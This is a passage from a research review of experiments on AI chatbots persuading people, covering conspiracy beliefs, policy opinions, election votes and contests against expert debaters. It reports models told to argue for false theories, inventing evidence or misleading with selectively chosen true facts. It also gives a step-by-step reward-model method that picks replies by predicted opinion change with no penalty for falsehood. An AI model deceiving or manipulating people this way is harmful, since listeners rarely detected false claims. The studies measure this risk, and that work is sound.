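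This reversal was probably so large partly because the correction came within minutes, and people learned at the same time that the first chatbot had tried to deceive them, which is a good reason to discard everything it said. Someone misled outside an experiment may hear a correction weeks later, or never, and may not connect it with the earlier conversation. The researchers could not ethically leave the false beliefs uncorrected to see how long they lasted, so there is no equivalent of the two-month result from 2024 for conspiracy theories that a chatbot has argued for.

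### What an instruction to be accurate changed

The third experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o again, but the researchers no longer allowed it to invent evidence. They told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, so the instruction cut its effect by roughly two-thirds. The team had not preregistered this experiment separately and labels its results exploratory.

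Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of bunking conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. Once it began to set out accurate information, it often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points across that 15%. In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory, but its persuasive effect was only about 8 points, or 64% of the ordinary version's.

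The paper attributes the drop largely to the model switching sides, but its figures suggest a more even split. If every conversation had gone like the 85% that promoted the theory, the rise would have been about 8 points instead of 12. The other conversations brought the average down from about 8 to under 5. So the accuracy requirement also weakened the case for the theory even when the model still argued for it.

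The fourth experiment returned to instructions that allowed invented evidence and used four newer models with their normal safeguards. The table shows the results of all four experiments when the models were assigned to argue for the conspiracy theory. A separate AI system with web access checked the claims, and "false" means it scored a claim below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model arguing for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false | Share of conversations in which it tried |
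|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | 22.8% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% | 21% |

When instructed to promote the conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and explicitly refused in another 15.6%. People who talked with it believed the theory less afterward. Nobody had told it to be accurate, so this behavior must come from how OpenAI built or trained it. The other three models mostly followed the instruction, although their developers have safeguards too. Newer models may behave differently, but the result shows that a capable model can resist such instructions and that developers can't assume it will do so by default.

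Models that made more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. More than 80% of the claims from Gemini and Grok were false, about twice the share for Claude, yet Claude raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of falsehood, but it seems unlikely that the number of false claims a model makes is enough to predict how persuasive it is.

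### Misleading with true statements

Even under the accuracy instruction, bunking raised belief somewhat. Some false claims remained, but they can't explain much of the rise. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. A model can choose facts that look suspicious, leave out the context that explains them, or place two true statements side by side so that the reader infers a connection. For example, a model arguing that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 could truthfully report that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba, a plan known as Operation Northwoods. It could leave out that President Kennedy's administration rejected the plan,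 as well as the large body of evidence about who carried out the 2001 attacks. A reader who checked the 1962 claim would find it correct and might trust the rest of the argument more.

Costello and colleagues distinguish whether each claim is true from whether the conclusion the claims support is true. Fact-checkers usually work on single claims, and so do most people who check a chatbot's answer by looking up a statistic. Neither would catch an argument that misleads by including some facts and leaving out others. Asking for the strongest evidence on the other side would be a better check here.

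Choosing facts to support a conspiracy theory is harder when the theory is false and the claims must be accurate, because many of the most relevant facts count against it. This is probably why GPT-4o, when instructed to be accurate, sometimes began by arguing for a theory and ended by debunking it. A model could write a one-sided case from true statements much more easily for a claim with good evidence on both sides, so the accuracy instruction might protect people less. The experiments on political argument come closer to that situation.

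### Whether truth has an advantage

These experiments give little sign that the true side wins on average when a model is allowed to make false claims. The true side does better when the model has to be accurate, because good accurate arguments for a false theory are harder to find. This advantage comes mainly from the limits on what the model can say rather than from readers' judgment, since readers in the first experiment rated the honest and dishonest chatbots as about equally unbiased.

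*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study from Penn State and the University of Georgia that supports the same conclusion. People were more inclined to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the answers made people more sceptical. Being able to check claims may give readers some of the advantage that readers in the conspiracy experiments lacked.

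Two results suggest that people aren't entirely indifferent to truth. The first is that debunking conspiracy theories produced more large changes of mind than arguing for them did. Debunking may show a person that the specific evidence they relied on is wrong, while a good argument for a theory can leave obvious doubts unanswered. But dropping a conspiracy theory also means returning to what most people around them think, which may be easier whatever the evidence. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

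In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Beliefs had moved about as far in both directions with these models, so people seem to hold a new conspiracy belief more cautiously than a new doubt, perhaps because they worry about looking foolish. Nobody posted anything, so what people do online could differ.

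Few of the conspiracy theories in these experiments were true. The fact-checking system classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true, so the true side was nearly always the one that rejected the conspiracy. The experiments therefore can't show whether accuracy would help a model persuade people of something true but surprising when the conventional view is wrong. The 2024 study included a few real conspiracies, but not enough to answer this question. Everyone in the two-sided experiments was undecided at the start, and a committed believer or a firm sceptic might respond differently to the same arguments.

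In everyday use, a chatbot usually has no instruction to promote a falsehood. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. So when chatbots haven't been told to argue a side, their answers about well-known falsehoods tend to favour the truth.

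## What makes a chatbot's political argument work

Unlike most conspiracy theories, political questions usually have good evidence on both sides. Two large studies of persuasion on such questions appeared on the same day in December 2025. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues examined which features make a chatbot persuasive. In *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during three national election campaigns (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025).

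### The features that changed

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training in persuasion, its instructions and the personal information it had about the listener. They ran three studies with 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. They counted 76,977 participants from 42,357 separate accounts, because some people took part more than once.

The researchers also fact-checked what the models told people. GPT-4o picked out the checkable claims in each message, and a version of it with web search scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

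On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much each change added to the effect and how it altered the share of claims that scored above 50 for accuracy.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training (open models) | +1.8 | higher |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
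| Picking the best of 12 candidate replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 | no figure |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text | +2.9 to +3.6 | no figure |

The researchers gave all the open models, which anyone can download and modify, the same conversational training. These models therefore differed mainly in size, and the larger ones persuaded people more. Among the companies' own models, which had each been trained differently, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger.

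The most surprising number in the table is the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer one was ahead by 3.5 points, though they were probably the same size. By the study's estimate, a model would need more than a hundred times as much computation to gain that much from size alone. The comparison shows that later training matters a lot, but outsiders can't tell which part of it matters because they don't know what OpenAI changed between the versions.

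### How a model learns to persuade by choosing its replies

The researchers tried two ways to train models specifically to persuade. In one, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This hardly helped, possibly because some of the people in those conversations were easy to persuade, and the model learned to copy ordinary arguments that had worked on them.

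The other method used a second model, called a reward model, to score replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o argued about politics, along with people's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
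4. The reward model scored each candidate, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

Suppose someone says that a carbon tax would hurt poor families. The persuading model might draft one reply that gives figures on rebates, another that tells a story, and a third that asks a question. The person sees only the reply that the reward model scores highest. This selection doesn't make the persuading model better at arguing. The reward model was trained only on changes in opinion, so its training didn't penalize false claims that people found convincing.

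Using a reward model to choose replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open models, from about 6 points to about 9, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper. That matched or beat the older GPT-4o. A co-author quoted in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) concludes that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The replies people received support this, but the reward model that chose them was a version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to copy the method on a laptop would also need a good scoring model and thousands of rated conversations to train it on.

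The method helped the companies' own models much less, by 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent answers, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. The gain might also have been larger if the reward model could switch between styles of argument, but every candidate reply at a given turn followed the same assigned style.

### Facts worked better than stories or moral appeals

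The instructions covered eight approaches. When the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.3 points. Telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. Other instructions were to tell stories, to say that many people already agreed, or to borrow techniques from parliamentary debates.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two well-known techniques, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, for example by defending environmental rules to a conservative as patriotic. Deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before making any argument. Both techniques may still work when people use them, since they depend on seeming to care and, as the researchers note, listeners may find a chatbot less empathetic than a person.

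Giving models personal information about the people they talked to did little to make them more persuasive. Some models received the person's first rating and written reasons, and others also received details such as age, education and party. No version added more than one point. This fits the small difference that Jiang and colleagues found between their standard and personalised chatbots. A chatbot that knows nothing about someone at the start can still respond to what they say, so personal details may add little that the conversation doesn't reveal. The result also suggests that much the same arguments work on most people, because personal information would have helped more if each group needed its own argument.

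### Conversation compared with a written message

A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by about 10.5. So a message that takes a minute to read had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The rest may not come from the back-and-forth. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people also read more text and spent longer on the topic. A fairer test would compare a conversation with an equally long article. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such studies were much smaller. A study with a few hundred people in each group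 could easily miss a three-point advantage.

A month after the first study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points of an initial shift of about 9. In the conspiracy experiments, the effect had barely faded after two months. Shifts in political attitudes may fade faster because people keep hearing about taxes or immigration from other people, while few hear a new defence of a conspiracy theory they have just given up.

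### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation to explain why some versions persuaded better than others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

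The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident, go into more detail or write longer replies, and any of these could persuade. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, but with so few instructions, the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a model lost its advantage over trained debaters when its replies were slower and shorter. This result fits the explanation, but making replies slower and shorter changes several things at once.

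Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate, but the share was lower in the versions that persuaded best. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. A model asked for more and more evidence probably uses up the well-established facts first, then turns to weaker ones or invents them.

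Greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy. The larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than the smaller ones, and training models on past conversations improved their accuracy without making them less persuasive. Accuracy fell when someone pushed a model to be more persuasive, and also between two versions of GPT-4o whose differences nobody outside OpenAI can examine.

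False claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims, rather than a source of persuasion. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The statistics support this, since versions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

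The direct test was weak, however. When the researchers told one large model to make up evidence, it persuaded no better than before, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or about one extra false claim in every 40. That change is too small to show what heavy lying would do. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to be accurate cut the model's power to promote a false theory by roughly two-thirds. False claims probably help a persuader more when few true ones are available, and on most policy questions there are plenty of true ones.

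The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most effective model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. In those conversations, people's opinions had actually moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across the whole study.

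### Voters who already know the candidates

Most of the British participants were discussing policies they had probably thought little about. Polls showed moderate support on the first ten issues, so opinions had room to move in both directions. A presidential election is a harder test, as one of *Nature*'s referees points out in the peer review file for Lin and colleagues' paper, titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) in manuscript. The referee says that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people often assume opinions of Donald Trump hardly change.

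A simple calculation shows why people are harder to persuade on subjects they already know well. Suppose a person's opinion is the average of everything they have heard on a subject, with each item scored from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). One voter has heard 200 things about a candidate, with an average of 30. A chatbot adds ten arguments in favour, each scored 100, and the average rises to (200 × 30 + 10 × 100) / 210, or about 33. Another person has heard only ten things about a housing policy, also with an average of 30. Ten arguments scored 100 raise that person's average to 65. Real opinions aren't simple averages, and party loyalty can hold a preference in place whatever the arguments. But research on human persuasion also finds that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about.

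Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In 2025 they repeated the experiment in Canada, with chatbots that supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots that supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

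After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, as Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report. This is well under half the average shift in the British policy experiments. The supplement to the *Nature* paper also shows what people said they would do if the election were held that day:

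| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra people intending to vote for that candidate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the opponent, so it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. A single conversation had a smaller effect. In the pro-Harris group, for example, the share who intended to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points.

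The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. American voters' views were probably more settled. Many Americans had followed Trump for a decade, whereas Carney had entered electoral politics only that year, so many Canadians knew less about him. But the countries differ in so many ways that the experiments can't confirm this explanation.

In the United States, the chatbots weakened or changed some people's preferences. They also made people who already supported a candidate more likely to say they would vote, by about 2.5 points, after hearing the case for that candidate. This increase came mostly from people who were not already certain to vote. Opponents who heard the same case became neither more nor less likely to vote. In Canada, the chatbots did not reliably raise turnout intentions overall, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski one did.

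About a third of the American effect on candidate preference remained after more than a month, close to the British result. Another referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people crossed the midpoint. The voting question is useful here because it records a choice. But the American analysis of it was exploratory, and people who say in a survey that they would vote differently don't have to follow through.

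### Compared with political advertising

In *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, Petrova (2025) describes chatbots as often more effective than television advertisements. Lin and colleagues made this comparison using benchmarks from other research on campaign advertising, so differences between the studies could explain some of the gap.

More recently, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reached the same conclusion with better models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Earlier research had found chatbots no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods, so either the models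 have improved or the earlier tests missed a difference.

These comparisons measure the effect on people who take part. An advertisement takes half a minute and reaches people who didn't ask to see it, while a chatbot conversation takes several minutes and requires someone willing to talk about politics. If a campaign could get only one person in twenty to have the conversation, the effect on each participant would have to be twenty times as large to match an advertisement that everyone watched. People may also respond differently to political persuasion in everyday chatbot use than when a researcher pays them to take part.

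### Accuracy on each side, and arguments without facts

In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate statements than the pro-Harris one, even though the researchers had told both to be truthful. In a *Nature* commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model with fewer reliable sources for one side's case may make weaker claims for that side. The experiment also used AI to check facts, and a checker trained on similar text could share the imbalance, although the researchers did test its ratings.

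The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate, so an instruction to be truthful doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on both sides. This isn't evidence that inaccuracy helped, because that chatbot produced a slightly smaller change in votes, and one referee noted that accuracy did not predict how persuasive a conversation was.

The referees had also complained that the evidence about strategy was only correlational, since the American chatbots chose their own methods. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that had to argue without facts or evidence. In Canada, the share intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the pro-Poilievre chatbot could use facts and by 2.5 when it couldn't.

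This is better evidence than a count of claims because the researchers deliberately removed facts. But it is less consistent than it first appears, since the voting results show no clear difference between the two versions for Carney or for either Polish candidate. A question about vote choice doesn't detect people who come to like a candidate more without changing their vote, so it could easily miss a real difference. The safest reading is that facts can add a good deal to a political argument, and that a chatbot can still persuade some people without them.

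### Whether people were being informed

Hackenburg and colleagues' figures give some support to the idea that the chatbots persuaded people by educating them. If 16% of the 5.6 claims in an average conversation were inaccurate, about five were accurate and one was not. The same arithmetic gives about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones for the most persuasive conversations. People who had those conversations heard about three times as many true claims, but also about seven times as many false ones, and they had no easy way to tell them apart. At nine minutes per conversation, 22 claims would come to one every 25 seconds.

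As with paltering about conspiracy theories, perfect accuracy would not be enough. In a release that AIhub republished, Rand warns that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission." In the election experiments, American voters were randomly assigned to hear the case for Harris or the case for Trump, and they moved towards their assigned candidate. If the chatbots had given everyone a balanced picture, the two groups would have ended up closer together, but they moved further apart. Each voter was like a juror who has heard only one side, and who knows more about the case than before but may be worse placed to reach a verdict. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the ideal of persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

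People's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether they are better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbot versions people said they learned most from were also the most persuasive. But in the conspiracy experiments, people also said they had learned more from the chatbot that was misleading them. A better test would quiz people afterwards on facts that favour each side, including facts the chatbot had left out. People who had become better informed would do better on both sets of facts.

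A chatbot might persuade people even when it argues poorly. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates about British politics between 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models. More than 3,000 people compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine versions ranked above every student. The researchers also had a computer system decide each debate by the formal rules of argument, under which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. By that measure the models ranked much lower, and the students were competitive.

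Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between fluent writing and sound argument. The result may partly reflect the drift towards the other side that Jiang and colleagues measured, because under these rules a model that gives way loses even if its arguments were better. The readers also disagreed considerably about which excerpts were persuasive. The result does support the narrower conclusion that people's impression of who argued well can differ sharply from who defended their position successfully.

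A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* found the American results mildly reassuring. The chatbots were polite and fairly accurate, and the referee compared them with what people otherwise rely on, such as cable news, social media posts and the theories of friends and relatives. For someone who rarely follows politics, a chatbot might be an easy way to find accurate information. This defence is reasonable for an average conversation, where one claim in six was inaccurate, but much weaker for a chatbot that a campaign has tuned to persuade, where nearly one in three was.

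## Chatbots against debating champions and professional canvassers

A chatbot that moves political opinion by nine or ten points may be no better than a skilled person given the same few minutes. Researchers have compared language models with human persuaders since the first chatbots became popular, but until 2026 the humans were mostly amateurs, and neither group was clearly more persuasive.

### Rough parity in the early comparisons

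In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a test of written arguments on 28 topics where few people have firm views, such as rules for AI companions. Three people wrote about 250 words in support of each claim, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Anthropic's models wrote arguments for the same claims, and readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it. The human arguments moved readers slightly more than those by Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

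Anthropic averaged each model's results over four instructions. The most persuasive one let the model make up facts and sources. Anyone trying to win an argument would use only the best instruction, so the test may have understated how persuasive the models could be. It may also have understated how persuasive people could be, since none of the human writers were experts.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports live debates in which 900 people each faced either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Each participant had about ten minutes to defend a randomly assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

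People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them had 81% higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a person without that information. If we compare one debate of each kind and ignore ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds of greater agreement were 22% higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

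The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, is 0.07 instead of 0.04. The change is small and the evidence was already weak, but the corrected result fits the British political experiments, where personal information added less than one point.

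The human opponents in these debates were also easy to outperform. In every kind of debate except those with the personalised GPT-4, people tended to end up more attached to the side they had been told to defend, so an opponent who moved them even slightly the other way would have done better than the average human opponent.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the debate study by Salvi's team with six others, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference. The plausible range runs from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of models.

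The individual results differed far more than chance would explain, so the average combines comparisons that models won with others that people won. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages rather than conversations, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the review appeared. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a statistical model that considered the type of language model, the topic and the format together. It ranked conversations above single messages, but also GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that with 12 data points, such a model can fit random variation.

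### The experts and how they prepared

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give people the best possible chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. The first three were about political attitudes and the fourth about donations to charity. The human persuaders in the political experiments came from four groups:

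- 132 laypeople, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.
- 87 selected laypeople, who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- 56 elite debaters, who had competed at world championship level. Each held about five practice conversations with real participants beforehand.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and gave them the issues a week in advance.

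The experts could research their issues before the conversations and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The researchers set the experts against models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They instructed the models to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025).

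Each listener discussed one of ten British policy questions by text. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people 13.9 points further towards its side than the control conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its effect was 8.2 points larger than that of laypeople, 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters and 5.9 points larger than that of canvassers. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the control did, and the AI had nearly twice their effect. The AI's lead over the debaters rose to 6.0 points when Hackenburg and colleagues compared them only with the AI conversations in the same experiment.

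The researchers also looked for individual people who could match the AI and found none. Persuaders within each group seemed to differ very little, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that is right, even an unusually good debater would be several points behind the AI. But debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, and listeners differ a great deal in how easily they change their minds, so the test could have missed an exceptional persuader. It also included no experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople.

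Human persuaders couldn't catch up with the AI just by adopting its strategy of citing facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more or less persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Coaching did not close the gap

The debaters had received no feedback on their persuasiveness during the first experiment. Before the second, 43 of them got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

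The AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the first experiment, so the coaching may have helped. But the researchers did not randomly assign debaters to coaching or no coaching within the same experiment. The debaters might have improved through practice alone, and the two experiments also used different listeners.

Coaching can show debaters which facts to use, but it can't teach them to type as much as the AI in the same time. After coaching, the debaters wrote 59 words per message, up from 54, and took 110 seconds to reply, up from 95. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Over six messages, a debater would write about 350 words and the AI about 1,760, five times as many.

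### The AI at human speed

To test whether speed and length explained the lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies:

1. They measured the debaters' messages in the first experiment and set targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.
2. For every reply, the software picked a waiting time at random from a range around 92 seconds, so that the delays varied as they do with a person.
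3. They instructed each model to write messages of the target length. The models followed this loosely, with some writing too much and others too little.
4. Each day they adjusted the instruction to correct for the messages so far.

The daily adjustment set the model's next target length at (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it meets that target in the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51.

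In practice the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, close to the debaters but not exactly the same.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When slowed to human speed, an ordinary commercial model with a page of instructions was about as persuasive as world-class debaters who had trained specifically to beat it. This is good evidence that the AI's lead over experts came from how much it could write in the time available. But even the slowed AI kept roughly two thirds of its effect.

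The test can't separate the effects of length and delay, because the researchers changed both at once. A listener who waits a minute and a half for each reply may start doing something else, and listeners enjoyed the slowed conversations less. An experiment that gave some people long, slow replies and others short, fast ones could show which matters more.

Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so the human debaters wrote more than it did. GPT-4 still did about as well as people when it had no personal information about its opponents, and better when it did. A model therefore doesn't need to write at length to beat an ordinary person, though it may need to do so to beat a champion.

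### More claims in the same conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think long replies matter because of the number of checkable claims they contain. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed AI made about 12, compared with an average of 5.6 in the 2025 political experiments.

Across 13 kinds of persuader, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The relationship was about equally strong among people and among models. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that padding an argument would not have helped.

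Each additional claim adds less as the number of claims grows. Going from 12 claims to 37, about three times as many, added 4.2 points. If the number of claims fully explained that gain, each doubling would add about 2.6 points, so a persuader using 37 claims would need 74 to gain another 2.6.

The listeners' ratings support this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. It lowered their enjoyment and sense of being understood by only about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human.

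More claims could change a mind in several ways. Each one might persuade the listener a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, such as the cost of a policy for someone who worries about taxes. Or listeners might not weigh the claims, and just conclude that a side with so much to say must be right. That would be close to deference, and they would have learned little about whether the policy was good. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

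The 89% is also less conclusive than it sounds, because it describes averages for 13 kinds of persuader, including only a handful of human groups, and averages hide most of the differences between individual conversations. As in the 2025 experiments, the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. The explanation is plausible because several results are consistent with it, but all of them share this weakness.

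### Listeners rarely noticed false claims

If making more claims persuades people better, it matters whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones. After each conversation, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and an automatic fact-checker measured the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation between the two was 0.05, which means that differences in accuracy explained about a quarter of one percent of the differences in suspicion.

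Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with how much people changed their views. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, as we would expect if false claims also persuade people. In the conspiracy experiments, too, people had rated the honest and dishonest chatbots as about equally unbiased.

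A listener's general impression of honesty, which is what most people rely on in a conversation, was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy here. People may still be able to recognise false claims. They had a median of 14 minutes, no particular reason to check anything, and in the AI conversations a new claim about every 23 seconds. They may also catch a single false statement without concluding that their partner is a liar. Mistakes by the automatic fact-checker would also weaken the correlation somewhat.

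Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. When listeners can't tell the difference, the accuracy of what they hear depends on whoever chooses and instructs the model.

### How many people changed sides

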